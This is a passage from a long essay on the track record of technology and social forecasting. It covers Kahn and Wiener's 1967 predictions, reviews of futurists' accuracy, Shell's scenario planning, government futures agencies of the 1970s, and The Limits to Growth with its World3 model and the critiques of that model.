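The list of innovations is easier to check. For Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, eight judges with scientific and industrial backgrounds independently rated each item on a five-point scale:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1, "Bingo" | A remarkable prediction that came true |
| 2, "Okay" | A good prediction that came true |
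| 3, "Not Yet" | It might still happen |
| 4, "Oops" | Wrong |
| 5, "What?" | What were they thinking? |

An item counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the hundred passed. This rule was stricter than it looks, because an item failed with an average of 2.125 if one judge gave it a 3 and the other seven gave it a 2. With one 3, it could pass only if another judge found the prediction remarkable enough for a 1.

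The futurist Andy Hines went through the same list and judged that 49 per cent of the items had clearly happened by the end of the century and another 25 per cent had come close. Rantanen (2007) counted only about 20. The wording of the items explains much of this disagreement.

Item 82 was "Direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers". It names both the technology and who would receive it, and by 2000 millions of homes had satellite dishes. The judges agreed on this item and put it among the four best. But it may not have been an impressive forecast, because satellites were already relaying television across the Atlantic in 1967.

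Items 35 and 19, both on human hibernation, were among the four worst forecasts. Item 35 was hibernation for "months to years", which nobody has achieved. Item 19, hibernation for hours or days, is less clearly a failure. The Daedalus version put "hibernation" in quotation marks and added "for medical purposes". In the 1990s, doctors were already cooling some unconscious patients for a day or more to protect their brains, which a generous judge could count as a success.

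Item 66 was new techniques for keeping fit or acquiring physical skills. Albright's judges disagreed about it more than about almost any other item. If any new exercise class counts, the forecast was almost certain to come true. But Kahn and Wiener had said that each innovation would be important enough to make a significant change by itself, and a judge who applied that standard could reasonably mark it wrong.

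### How confident were Kahn and Wiener?

A hit rate of 45 per cent would be excellent if Kahn and Wiener had considered their forecasts long shots, but terrible if they had considered them near-certain. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, therefore tried to establish what probabilities they had in mind. Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each item a responsible person could argue "a great likelihood" of success by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. This could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 items to happen, or that they thought each of those 90 to 95 items was fairly likely, say 65 to 90 per cent.

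Muehlhauser drew evidence from a second list of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". That range runs from 17 per cent (odds of five to one against) to 83 per cent (five to one in favour). If everything on the second list was less likely than everything on the first, the hundred innovations must each have had a probability above 83 per cent. The words "almost certain" in Daedalus also support this reading.

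Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. In laboratory studies of general knowledge, untrained people who say they are 90 per cent sure are typically right 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Even if all of Hines's near misses counted as successes, only 74 per cent of the forecasts on the list would be right. The best defence is that Kahn and Wiener introduced the items as "areas" in which innovation would occur, which could require much less than the items seem to describe. But that reading would make many of the forecasts nearly worthless.

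Muehlhauser also pointed out that nobody had asked other experts in 1967 to estimate the same hundred items. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether Kahn and Wiener knew more than their contemporaries.

About 80 per cent of their forecasts in computing and communications were correct, while no other field did better than about half. Albright attributes this to steady improvements in cost and capability that were already visible in 1967, and advises forecasters to look for similar trends. But many of those successes depended on the same advances in electronics, so they are not independent evidence of skill. Albright's advice is also useful only to a forecaster who can tell which trends will last. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, points out that someone in 1966 who had extended past progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more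 than happened. Aircraft speeds, for instance, had risen for decades and then stopped rising.

### Do futurists have a poor record?

The programmer Dan Luu reviewed well-known futurists from a Wikipedia list and found that all of them had poor records. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had written that 86 per cent of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions were right, counting 115 of 147 as correct and another 12 as off by only a year or two. Luu graded the list Diamandis cited and found that 7 per cent were right. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10 per cent, while Alvin Toffler's predictions were mostly too vague to score.

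Luu blames poor forecasts on a habit of applying one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects the forecaster barely knows. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and that the annual increase would soon exceed a year. The actual increase was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Luu found better forecasts among people with deep knowledge of their own industries, such as the software engineer Steve Yegge, who scored 50 per cent. But Luu chose these people from memory because they had done well, so the comparison is weak evidence that expertise made the difference.

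Futurists' own assessments are more favourable. Hines (2009), in *How accurate are your forecasts*, reports about 67 per cent accuracy for forecasts by himself and his colleagues, and for those of Edward Cornish, the editor of *The Futurist*. Some of these forecasts came from a project for 18 large organisations, which asked the team to "take our best shot" at describing 2025. These scores deserve less weight than Albright's because Hines was judging his own team's work and 2025 was still 16 years away. Hines also argues that forecasts work best as a set of alternatives that provoke thought, and a hit rate cannot measure how well they do that.

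These percentages are not a fair way to rank forecasters. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 per cent in Luu's review, mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's rash ones. A futurist who attempts harder questions may know more but score lower. Still, the reviews give good reason to distrust futurists who advertise high accuracy, especially those who chose and marked the predictions themselves.

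### Scenarios at Shell

Royal Dutch Shell adopted scenarios in the early 1970s, and its planner Pierre Wack made them famous in business. Wack wanted scenarios to turn scattered economic and political information into "a framework for judgment" (quoted in Magee and Sussman 2008) and to keep managers from relying on one picture of the future. Planners still disagree about whether to attach probabilities to scenarios, a debate that Millett traces back to Kahn's time. Probabilities make scenarios easier to check and compare, but they can also lead managers to plan only for the most likely one.

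Wack's first scenarios at Shell combined obvious uncertainties, such as high or low demand, and gave managers little reason to change their plans. His team then studied the governments of the oil-exporting countries. Some were earning more than they could usefully spend, so they had good reason to leave oil in the ground. In 1972 the planners showed Shell's directors scenarios in which these governments restricted supply and prices rose sharply. The price of oil roughly quadrupled between October 1973 and January 1974.

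Wack still made some predictions. He looked for what he called predetermined elements, the consequences of events that had already happened. His example was heavy rain in the upper Ganges basin, from which people downstream can tell that a flood will arrive within days. The 1972 scenarios were valuable largely because they contained a well-argued forecast of how the exporters would behave.

By most accounts, Shell reacted to the oil shock faster than its rivals, for example by slowing its investment in refineries. Much of this history comes from Wack and his former colleagues. Nobody knows how Shell would have done without the scenarios, and companies that wrote scenarios and gained nothing from them had less reason to publicise their experience.

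Experiments on scenario building have given mixed results. In 1993 the decision researcher Paul Schoemaker reported that building scenarios generally led business students to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which helps if they start out overconfident. In work published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts who had imagined many detailed futures often gave those futures probabilities that added up to well over 100 per cent, because each one seemed more likely once they had thought it through. Both researchers measured people's judgements, and neither showed that organisations make better decisions when they use scenarios.

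## Futures research inside governments

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, futures researchers also found clients in national governments. Shell's planners had to convince one company's directors, but in government, ministers, officials and rival parties could all help or block the work. West Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the United States each tried a different way of organizing this research.

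### Planning in Bonn

During the 1950s, many West German politicians distrusted central planning because it reminded them of East Germany. The long boom made them more ambitious, and by the late 1960s politicians of several parties wanted a more scientific way of governing. When Willy Brandt became chancellor in 1969, his minister in the Chancellery, Horst Ehmke, turned its small planning staff into a full department. The department's head, the economist Reimut Jochimsen, wanted to coordinate the plans of every ministry, eventually for 12 to 15 years ahead. From early 1970, the ministries sent the department monthly data sheets on the important projects they planned for the following six months. The department entered these into a computer and shared the results with every ministry.

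The Berlin Centre for Futures Research, which opened in 1968, offered to help. Its chief executive, Heinz Hermann Koelle, was an aerospace engineer who had worked at NASA with the rocket designer Wernher von Braun. He wanted to support political decisions with systems analysis, which models a city or a ministry as a set of connected parts. Seefried traces the collaboration through the government's files in *Zukünfte* (2015). Early in 1970, Koelle spoke to a group of officials working on administrative reform. The group's chairman, Adolf Theis, was delighted and wrote that nobody else in West Germany was doing anything like it.

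### A warning system for a city

Koelle and seven other researchers were building the Berlin Simulation Model, or BESI, for West Berlin's government. The reform group in Bonn helped pay for it. The researchers planned to divide the condition of the city into sectors and each sector into components, and to choose indicators to measure them. Politicians would then set a target value, a deadline and a threshold for each indicator. Once the researchers had entered real data, the computer would issue a warning whenever an indicator was heading past its threshold. It would also simulate the likely effects of decisions the government was considering.

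The researchers thought they could take many of the goals from the mayor's policy statement. If the mayor had promised good homes at fair rents, they would have had to turn this into, for example, a maximum average rent and a minimum number of new flats. But politicians often leave a word like "fair" undefined because their supporters disagree about it. Someone would also have had to decide how large a rise in rents was acceptable in return for a thousand extra flats. That is a political choice, although a model can show its consequences. Koelle thought that describing the city thoroughly was mainly a matter of effort.

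BESI never got past its pilot stage. The group in Bonn withdrew its funding in 1972 and the city government did so in 1974.

### Recording what officials assumed

In April 1971 the Centre won a larger contract to develop planning aids for the federal administration. The contract was worth two million marks, or two and a half million with follow-up work. Two of its three projects dealt with energy and transport. The third, led by the sociologist Helmut Klages, was the Experimental Integrating Planning and Decision-making System, or EIPE.

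EIPE addressed a real problem. Officials several levels below a minister prepare the options the minister chooses from, and their assumptions affect which options the minister sees. If road planners expect traffic to double while energy planners expect petrol to run short, two ministries can work against each other for years without noticing. Klages's team wanted to collect such assumptions in an information system that all ministries could use, partly to detect coming crises.

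The original plan was to interview officials about their goals and then build a simulation of the effects of different decisions. Fritz Scharpf, a political scientist who advised the reform group, had doubts and asked for a narrower, more manageable project. The Centre and the Chancellery agreed to record only what officials assumed about the world outside their offices. Four Centre employees (two political scientists, a sociologist and a business graduate) were to work for about three months as assistants in selected sections of four ministries, interview the officials there and sort what they learned into categories.

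Officials soon objected. One section of the Chancellery pointed out that the researchers had no administrative experience, and feared that officials would end up doing most of the work. The reform group saw little use in collecting personal assumptions that would change whenever someone moved to another job. Officials also had reason to worry about their own discretion, because the researchers wanted to measure how much freedom each section had in preparing decisions. One purpose was to bring the administration closer to the government's political line.

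Many officials also couldn't understand what the Centre wrote. Most of them were lawyers, while the researchers used the vocabulary of cybernetics and described their subject in phrases such as "the deliberation space of decision-preparation work". Even Theis complained that the texts were hard to follow. In 1973 another member of his group said that the Centre was merely translating the government's own ideas into inflated language.

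In May 1973 the ministries agreed to close EIPE. The reform group found nothing in EIPE's final report that officials could put directly into practice. By then the group was concentrating on a study by the management consultants McKinsey, who had designed a procedure linking the agriculture ministry's programmes to its budget. Officials considered this approach pragmatic, and the government implemented it.

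### The researchers' faults and outside causes

The officials were not neutral judges, since the researchers had come to study them. The Centre blamed the failure on officials who refused to share their background knowledge, and this was probably partly true. But Scharpf was an outside academic and Theis had been the Centre's keenest supporter, so their criticisms are hard to dismiss as bureaucratic self-defence. Seefried adds that the Centre failed to coordinate its own three projects while advising the government on coordination.

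The Study Group for Systems Research had much the same experience. Between 1968 and 1971 it received more than 1.1 million marks to analyse how the Chancellery worked. It designed twelve models of the Chancellery's functions, but officials complained that they would still have to choose among them. They also said that the group's advice on telephones merely pointed out that new equipment existed, which any official could have discovered. Helmut Krauch, one of the group's leaders, told a news magazine that working with old-fashioned lawyers caused a thousand difficulties. Since two separate teams failed in such similar ways, a few unsuitable people at the Berlin Centre are unlikely to have been the only problem.

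The planners also faced political opposition. Other ministries feared that the Chancellery's planning department would take away their influence, and cabinet members mocked it as a child's steam engine. The finance minister, Helmut Schmidt, prevented the department from linking its plans directly to the budget. Ehmke had to move to another ministry in 1972, and Jochimsen left the following year. By the summer of 1971 it was clear that the government couldn't afford all its reforms. After the oil crisis, ministries had to fight over a smaller budget, and the planning department had no way to settle these disputes. Schmidt became chancellor in 1974.

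These changes would probably have led the Centre to lose its large contracts eventually, but they do not explain why EIPE produced so little. The ministries decided to end EIPE five months before the oil crisis began, and officials were still willing to work with McKinsey when money was already tight. What finally ended BESI is less clear, because the city withdrew its funding after the crisis.

The Centre's transport project is a useful comparison because it was part of the same contract and faced the same political troubles. The transport ministry had insisted that the researchers concentrate on software for a database it was already building. In 1974 a ministry official reported that the work contained many valuable suggestions, and the ministry used the Centre's system of goals when it updated the national transport plan. Even so, the head of the section considered the models too formal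 and saw no urgent need to develop them further. The Centre's methods had some value when a ministry had a definite task and kept the researchers to it.

Officials could also welcome a study that turned out to be badly wrong. In 1968 the Chancellery asked Prognos, an economic research firm, how to secure long-term growth. Prognos forecast growth of 4.4 per cent a year for the next ten to fifteen years. The planning department criticised the study for offering one solution when politicians needed alternatives, but it found many of the ideas useful. Growth then fell sharply and averaged only about half the forecast over the next fifteen years.

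### Sweden's Secretariat for Futures Studies

In 1967 Sweden's academy of engineering proposed a government institute for technological forecasting. Critics on the left protested against leaving the future to experts. *Governing the future* (Andersson and Keizer, 2014) describes how Prime Minister Olof Palme then had a working group reconsider the idea under Alva Myrdal, a social scientist and leading Social Democrat. The group wanted researchers to work out alternative futures that citizens could discuss, and to represent the interests of later generations. It rejected prediction as the main purpose. In 1972 it sent its proposals to trade unions, research institutions and civic groups, and part of the proposals also appeared as a cartoon.

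The Secretariat for Futures Studies opened inside the Swedish prime minister's office in February 1973. Its main task was to use social science to encourage public debate about the future, but the government also wanted it to inform policy. Its founders had thought hard about keeping experts under democratic control but had done much less to protect the Secretariat from party politics. The staff agreed on their first four subjects with the prime minister. The Liberal Party objected that a Social Democratic government had created an agency to promote socialist futures. In 1975 two members, Göran Bäckstrand and Lars Ingelstam, published an essay proposing laws and taxes to cut the country's consumption in several areas, and it started a heated debate in the press. The same year, the Secretariat gained a parliamentary representative after complaints that parliament had too little control over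 it.

The Secretariat's best-known study, *Solar versus Nuclear* (1978), compared a Sweden run on renewable energy with one run on nuclear power. It described what each would mean for Swedish society, including which investments would make it difficult to change course later, without trying to judge which was more likely. The book sold 25,000 copies and helped prepare the public debate before the 1980 referendum on nuclear power. Voters favoured a gradual phase-out, though Sweden still has nuclear power stations.

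Many readers used the study in ways its authors had not intended. Haikola (2023) found in *Framtidens fragmentering* that opponents of nuclear power often changed the picture of "Solar Sweden". The study described a large programme of reform that would need a strong central government to decentralise energy production. In the press, Solar Sweden often became a radically decentralised alternative to the existing society. The Secretariat had reached a wide public, as Myrdal's group had hoped, but it couldn't control how people used its ideas.

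A centre-right government moved the Secretariat out of the prime minister's office and into a research council. Andersson and Keizer date the move to 1979 and Haikola to 1980. A few years later the Secretariat became an independent institute, which still carries out social research but never regained its connection to government. Haikola cites Ingelstam, a former head of the Secretariat, who observed that two official inquiries in the 2000s recommended more long-term thinking in government without mentioning this earlier attempt.

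### The Dutch Scientific Council for Government Policy

In 1970 Dutch social scientists and senior civil servants also alarmed people by proposing a powerful planning council within the government. The Working Group 2000, whose members came from churches and the New Left, called this a pact between policymakers and experts over the future. The government decided the proposal went too far, and in November 1972 it installed a Scientific Council for Government Policy instead.

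A 1976 act of Parliament defined the Council's powers. The Council was to supply scientifically sound information about long-term developments and help the government set priorities. Legislators chose the word "information" over "advice" because they did not want experts to govern. Members served for five years, longer than the four years between elections, and chose their own subjects after consulting ministers and other interested groups. The government had to respond to each report within three months. Ministers could reject a report's conclusions, but these rules made it hard for them to stop the work or ignore it.

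In 1973 the Council started a forecast of Dutch society as a whole for the next 25 years. The researchers planned to combine sixteen studies of different areas. Andersson and Keizer report that this proved too difficult, so the Council extended current trends instead. It offered two variants, one with economic growth of about 3 per cent a year and the other with growth falling gradually to zero by 2000. The chairman admitted to the prime minister that the Council had chosen this approach because "we are not capable of doing it differently".

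People inside and outside the Council considered the study a failure when it appeared in 1977. Prime Minister Joop den Uyl complained that it ignored how citizens and politicians might react to the trends. The growth figure in the first variant proved quite accurate, since the Dutch economy grew by an average of 2.5 to 3 per cent a year until 2000. But nobody could know this in 1977, and the Council had set out to provide much more than a growth rate.

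The study mainly influenced the Council itself, which gave up forecasting society as a whole. It published two narrower futures studies, in 1980 and 1983, that attracted little attention, and then turned to policy advice based on research. The Council still exists and takes part in Dutch public debate.

### The US Office of Technology Assessment

Congress founded its Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 largely because its members distrusted the advice they got from the executive branch. Officials from its agencies brought their own specialists to hearings, and few members of Congress could question them on equal terms. Representative Chuck Mosher told the House that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned". Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, concludes that the wish for independent technical advice mattered more than the original concern about technology's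 effects on the environment.

The founding law of the Office of Technology Assessment required it to give Congress early indications of the probable benefits and harms of new technology. Its staff compared possible policies without recommending one. Six senators and six representatives sat on its governing board, with equal numbers from each party, and the board appointed the director for up to six years. Committee chairs and the board could request studies, and the director could start one after consulting the board. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the Office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other publications. Its budget rose from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995.

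One of the Office's most disputed studies concerned President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shield the United States from nuclear missiles. In a 1984 paper for the Office, the physicist Ashton Carter concluded that a perfect or nearly perfect defence was so unlikely that the government should not base its policy on one. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused the Office of political bias and of revealing sensitive information. The director, Jack Gibbons, asked three experts to review the paper, and they advised him not to withdraw it. Heritage objected that these reviewers were unsympathetic to missile defence. Carter's conclusion has held up well, since the programme ended in 1993 without producing such a shield. But the study made enemies for the Office, and in 1988 Senator Jesse Helms was still calling its work on missile defence "pernicious and distorted".

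Yet the same Heritage paper praised the Office for its quality control and said it performed an important function for Congress. A more practical complaint was that a full report could take 18 months or longer, by which time Congress had sometimes already decided. Some members also thought the Office duplicated other agencies' work, a worry that Kunkle traces to the original debates about founding it.

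Republicans took control of both houses of Congress in January 1995 and began cutting its staff. *Fact Sheet* (Graves and Schuman, 2019) attributes the Office's closure to their pledge to make these cuts. Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the spending bill in the House, conceded that the Office had "done a good job" and employed good professionals, but argued that other agencies could take over its essential work. Members who wanted to save it proposed moving most of its analysts into the Congressional Research Service, with about two-thirds of the Office's funding. The proposal did not become law, and the Office closed that year.

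Congress removed the Office's funding but never repealed the law that created it. In 2019 the House voted to give the Office $6 million, but the final spending act gave it nothing. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020) notes that a few legislators try to revive the Office every couple of years. Meanwhile, Congress has paid its auditors, the Government Accountability Office, to do some of the same work. The auditors published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, and in 2019 planned to expand their science and technology staff from 49 to 140 analysts.

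### Respect and security

The Office of Technology Assessment had the strongest reputation of the four bodies. Its law divided its board equally between the parties, which helped protect its management from party control, but the majority in Congress still decided whether to fund it. The Dutch Council was much less successful at the work it was founded to do, yet it has continued for more than thirty years since the American office closed.

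The Council's legal protection probably helped, as did its willingness to abandon a task it couldn't perform. The political system may have mattered just as much. Dutch parties govern in coalitions, so a party that wanted to abolish the Council would have needed its partners' agreement. In Washington, one party could remove an agency's funding while cutting many other things, although the president still had to sign the bill.

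A powerful patron gave much weaker protection. The Berlin Centre depended on a handful of enthusiasts, and by the end of 1973 Theis, Ehmke and Jochimsen had all left the posts from which they had supported it. Sweden's prime minister took a personal interest in the Secretariat, but its place in his office made it look partisan to the opposition. It survived by moving away from the people it was supposed to advise, which gave its researchers more independence but removed their direct route into policy.

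None of the four lost its place because its forecasts proved wrong. The Berlin Centre's main projects ended before they produced any forecasts worth checking. The Dutch Council disappointed its readers more than twenty years before anyone could compare its growth figures with the outcome. Carter was broadly right about missile defence.

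## The Limits to Growth: a computer model of the world and its critics

In 1972, a year before the Dutch Council began trying to forecast one country's future, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published results from a computer model of the whole world. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows et al., 1972) concluded that if population and industry kept growing as they had been, both would probably decline suddenly within a hundred years. The book sold about ten million copies. Many economists dismissed it, and people still argue about whether the world is following its projections.

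### From the Club of Rome to World3

The Club of Rome, which commissioned *The Limits to Growth*, grew out of a meeting in April 1968, when the Italian industrial manager Aurelio Peccei brought thirty scientists, economists, businesspeople and officials to Rome. Its members believed that poverty, pollution, insecure employment and urban sprawl affected one another so much that governments could no longer deal with them one at a time.

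Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT's management school, offered the Club a way to study such problems together. He had already applied control engineering to companies. For example, he traced waves of hiring and layoffs at some firms to managers who reacted too late or too strongly to changes in sales. He called his method system dynamics. In June 1970 he recommended it at a Club meeting in Switzerland, and on the flight home he sketched a model of the world.

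Forrester developed the sketch into World2, which he described in *World Dynamics* (1971). His former student Dennis Meadows led a separate team of 17 people, who built a larger model, World3, with money from the Volkswagen Foundation. Donella Meadows, a biophysicist married to Dennis, was lead author of *The Limits to Growth*. The two models are easy to confuse because they have the same general structure, but some of the best-known criticisms of World2 do not apply to World3.

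### How World3 worked

World3 had five linked sectors: population, agriculture, industry, non-renewable resources and pollution. Each sector contained stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down over time, such as people, farmland or factories. Flows changed the stocks. Births added people, for instance, and deaths removed them. The computer started in 1900 and moved forward in small steps to 2100, updating every stock by the same rule:

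*new level = old level + length of step × (inflow − outflow)*

Suppose a country has 100 units of industrial capital (factories and machines). If 5 units wear out in a year and companies build 7, the country ends the year with 102. If companies can afford to build only 4, it ends with 99, and its industry has begun to shrink.

The flows in turn depended on the stocks, which created feedback loops. More factories produced more output, some of which went into building still more factories. This positive loop made growth exponential. Negative loops held growth back. If the population rose while food production stayed the same, each person had less to eat, and more people died.

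The writer Brian Hayes translated the program line by line for his article *Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012). He found that only 33 of its roughly 150 equations described stocks and flows. The others described how one part of the model influenced another, and they needed more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values. Many involved choices that a reader of the book would not notice. Life expectancy, for example, depended on food, health services, pollution and crowding, and the team multiplied the four effects instead of adding them. A complete loss of health services would then have reduced life expectancy to zero, so the program kept it between 20 and 80 years.

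The team had good data for some of these relationships and almost none for others. Nobody knew how much a worldwide rise in pollution would shorten people's lives. Meadows and colleagues tried several possible curves in the model. The choice made little difference to the model's general behaviour, so they kept a curve they considered conservative. On that curve, pollution at ten times the 1970 level would hardly affect life expectancy, but at a hundred times the 1970 level it would shorten lives greatly.

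The model was also coarse. It had one world population with average characteristics, one resource that stood for every metal and fuel, and one class of long-lived pollutants such as lead, mercury and stable pesticides. It had no countries, trade or wars.

### Why growth with delays leads to overshoot

Many effects in World3 came years after their causes. A baby takes about 15 years to reach childbearing age, and some pollutants take 20 years to make people ill. In a related simulation, farmers began to cut their use of the insecticide DDT in 1970, but the amount in fish kept rising for 11 years and did not return to its 1970 level until 1995.

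Such delays do little harm when things change slowly. If something grows at a rate *r*, passes a safe limit, and keeps growing until people respond *d* years later, it reaches *e^(rd)* times the limit. With a delay of 20 years, something growing at 0.5 per cent a year ends up about 10 per cent over the limit, while something growing at 3.5 per cent reaches twice the limit. Meadows and colleagues compared this to driving blindfolded on instructions from a passenger, which is safe only at very low speed.

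A population that overshoots its limit may simply fall back to it without collapsing. The decline becomes much worse if the overshoot also damages whatever the population lives on, as when deer without predators eat so much that the soil washes away. World3 included several kinds of damage like this. Intensive farming eroded land, pollution reduced harvests, and industry used up nonrenewable resources.

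### How long would the chromium last?

The book explained the danger of exponential growth with a formula for mineral reserves. Let *s* be the number of years that known reserves would last at today's rate of use. If use grows at a rate *r*, the total used after *t* years is *(e^(rt) − 1)/r* times today's annual use. The reserves run out when this equals *s*, so:

*years left = ln(rs + 1)/r*

In 1970 the known reserves of chromium would have lasted 420 years at the current rate of use, but use was growing by 2.6 per cent a year. With that growth, they would last ln(*rs* + 1)/*r* years, where *r* is the growth rate, 0.026, and *s* is the 420 years. This gives about 95 years. Five times the reserves would raise *s* to 2,100, but the chromium would last about 154 years, only 59 years longer.

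The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that use keeps growing at the same rate until the last ton is gone. Long before that, a shortage would raise the price, and buyers would use less or switch to another metal. Meadows and colleagues knew this, and they also described a more detailed model with prices and substitution, in which chromium lasted 125 years, or 145 if a discovery doubled the reserves.

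A bigger weakness is that "known reserves" means only what companies have found and can extract at a profit. The book's table listed 455 billion barrels of oil, enough for 20 years if use kept growing, or 50 years if reserves were five times as large. The world has since burned about three times the amount in the table and still has large reserves, which shows that known reserves are a poor measure of how much people will eventually extract. The book did not predict that oil would run out in 1990, though many readers later remembered it that way.

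World3 started with a larger supply, enough of all resources to last 250 years at 1970 rates of use. By the same formula, if use grew by 4 per cent a year, this supply would run out in 60 years, and one twice as large would run out in 76. This helps to explain why doubling the resources made so little difference in the model.

### What the runs showed

In the standard run, historical policies and relationships continued unchanged. The simulated population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 3.5 billion in 1970, roughly as it had in reality. By 1970 industry had used only about 5 per cent of the original resources, but then it used them up quickly. As the best mines ran out, companies needed more and more capital to extract each ton and had less left to invest in new factories. Eventually factories wore out faster than companies could replace them. Farming and medicine had come to depend on industry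 for things like fertiliser and hospital equipment, so they declined too. The population kept growing for a while because so many people were young, and then fell as lack of food and health care raised the death rate.

The team then changed its assumptions to see whether it could prevent the collapse.

| Run | What the team changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Nothing | Resource depletion ended growth, and collapse followed |
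| Doubled resources | Twice the initial stock of resources | Industry grew larger, and pollution caused the collapse |
| Recycling and pollution control | Doubled resources; from 1975, a quarter of the resource use and pollution per unit of output | Farmland ran short, and food shortages caused the collapse |
| Technology in every sector | The same, plus doubled farm yields and perfect voluntary birth control | Food, resource and pollution crises came together before 2100 |
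| Stabilised world | Births equal to deaths from 1975 and no net industrial growth from 1990, plus recycling, pollution control and soil protection | No collapse before 2100 |

In the stabilised run, average income settled at about $1,800 a person, three times the world average then and half the American one. The team admitted that nobody could suddenly make births equal deaths, so it tried a looser version in which couples had effective contraception and wanted two children on average. The population grew larger and people were somewhat poorer than in the stabilised run, but there was still no collapse. When the team delayed the same policies until 2000, food and resource shortages followed.

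### Forecast or illustration?

Meadows and colleagues wrote that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction." They deliberately left the vertical scales off the graphs and made the dates vague because they wanted to show only what they called behaviour modes, such as steady growth, oscillation or collapse. They compared this to knowing that a ball thrown into the air will rise and then fall, without knowing where it will land. They also thought each run was valid only up to the point where growth ended, because nobody knew how people would behave in a collapse.

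But *The Limits to Growth* also said that, without major change, growth would "certainly stop within the next century, at the latest." Its first conclusion was that the most probable result of present trends was a sudden and uncontrollable decline. These are forecasts, even though they are conditional. The condition makes them hard to check, because some policies always change in a hundred years and a defender can say that the changes prevented the collapse.

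In its commentary at the end of the book, the Club of Rome wrote that the project was "not intended as a piece of futurology." Its purpose was to warn people so that they could prevent the crisis. But the Club also called for a significant change of direction within the decade, which made sense only if readers took both the model's warning and its rough timing seriously.

Dennis Meadows presented the results at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington on 2 March 1972. According to a blog post by the sustainability modelling researcher Ben Purvis, also titled *The Limits to Growth*, the full technical report did not come out until two years later. Until then, most reviewers had a short popular book with striking graphs and very few equations. The economist Wilfred Beckerman called it "a brazen, impudent piece of nonsense", and a New York Times review compared it to the computing rule "garbage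 in, garbage out".

The delay was a serious mistake. The team had said that a formal model was better than intuition because anyone could inspect its assumptions, but they asked the public to act on the model before most experts could do so.

### The Sussex critique

The most detailed criticism came from the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex. Thirteen of its researchers wrote a 14-chapter book, published in 1973 and best known by its international title, *Models of Doom*. They could examine World3 closely because Donella and Dennis Meadows had visited them in July 1972 and given them technical reports. *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity* (MacNeil, 2025) compares how the two groups used numbers and what each believed about technology.

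The Sussex researchers' main change was to add technical progress to the parts of the model that lacked it. In the MIT runs, recycling and pollution control improved in a single step, but the Sussex researchers let such technologies keep improving. In their reruns, the limits to farming moved beyond the period covered by the model. Making the change in every relevant sector postponed the collapse "indefinitely".

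A simple calculation shows why this assumption mattered so much. If industrial output grows by 4 per cent a year, it quadruples in about 35 years, so a single cut in pollution per unit of output to a quarter keeps total pollution from rising above its old level for only that long. If pollution per unit instead falls by nearly 4 per cent every year, total pollution never rises. Each group's assumption about technology therefore largely determined its conclusion.

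In its reply, which appeared in the international edition, the MIT team said it was not surprised that exponential growth could continue in a model with exponentially improving technology. The team saw technical progress as something that societies had to choose and pay for, and that often arrived late. Its own model had included some technical progress from the start, such as better health care, birth control and farming.

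Later experience gives each side some support. The world economy is now roughly five times as large as in 1970, while carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are about two and a half times as large. Emissions per unit of output have kept falling, as the Sussex group expected, but too slowly to stop the total from rising. Progress was much faster on some of the pollutants in World3, such as lead. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021.

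The Sussex group also criticised the quality of the data. Sam Cole and Ray Curnow wrote that without firm evidence, any relationship between pollution, farming and industry was arbitrary. The MIT team accused them of attacking "the straw man of perfection" and argued that governments had to decide with whatever knowledge they had. The need to decide was a fair reason to build a rough model, but it didn't show that the results were reliable. The MIT team had claimed that even fairly large changes in the numbers would not usually alter the model's general behaviour. In 1976 the researchers Vermeulen and de Jongh tested this claim and found the model "very sensitive" to small changes.

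The critics were not always better forecasters. William Page, who wrote the Sussex chapter on population, expected the MIT figures to be too low. *The Limits to Growth* had mentioned 7 billion people by 2000, about 900 million more than the actual population that year.

### Nordhaus and World2

In "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data" (1973), the American economist William Nordhaus attacked World2, Forrester's earlier model. He complained that Forrester had taken none of its relationships from data or empirical studies. He also objected that the model had almost no technical progress and no prices to encourage people to save scarce resources. He thought some of its relationships contradicted the evidence.

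Nordhaus's main example was population. He plotted birth rates against national income for several countries and compared them with a curve from World2. The data showed slower population growth in rich countries, while the curve seemed to show the opposite.

Forrester replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had isolated one relationship from a model in which several things changed at once. The curve for that relationship showed how birth rates would change if people became richer while their food, crowding and pollution stayed the same. In real countries these usually change with income, so the data could not be compared with that curve alone. When Forrester ran the complete model, birth rates fell as income rose, much as they had in reality.

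Forrester was right about this comparison, although getting the general direction right is a fairly easy test. His reply barely addressed the objections about prices and technology. The chemist Ugo Bardi defends Forrester in Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018) and suggests that the journal that published Nordhaus probably refused to print the reply. Bardi has no record of a refusal, but the reply appeared in a less prominent journal, where fewer economists would have seen it.

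The objection about population is much weaker against World3. Its team used data from many countries to show that birth rates fall as income rises, and built this into the model with a delay of a generation or two. The objection about prices does apply. In the model, extraction became more expensive as resources ran down, but the higher cost did not speed up the invention of substitutes or increase recycling.

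### Later versions and missed dates

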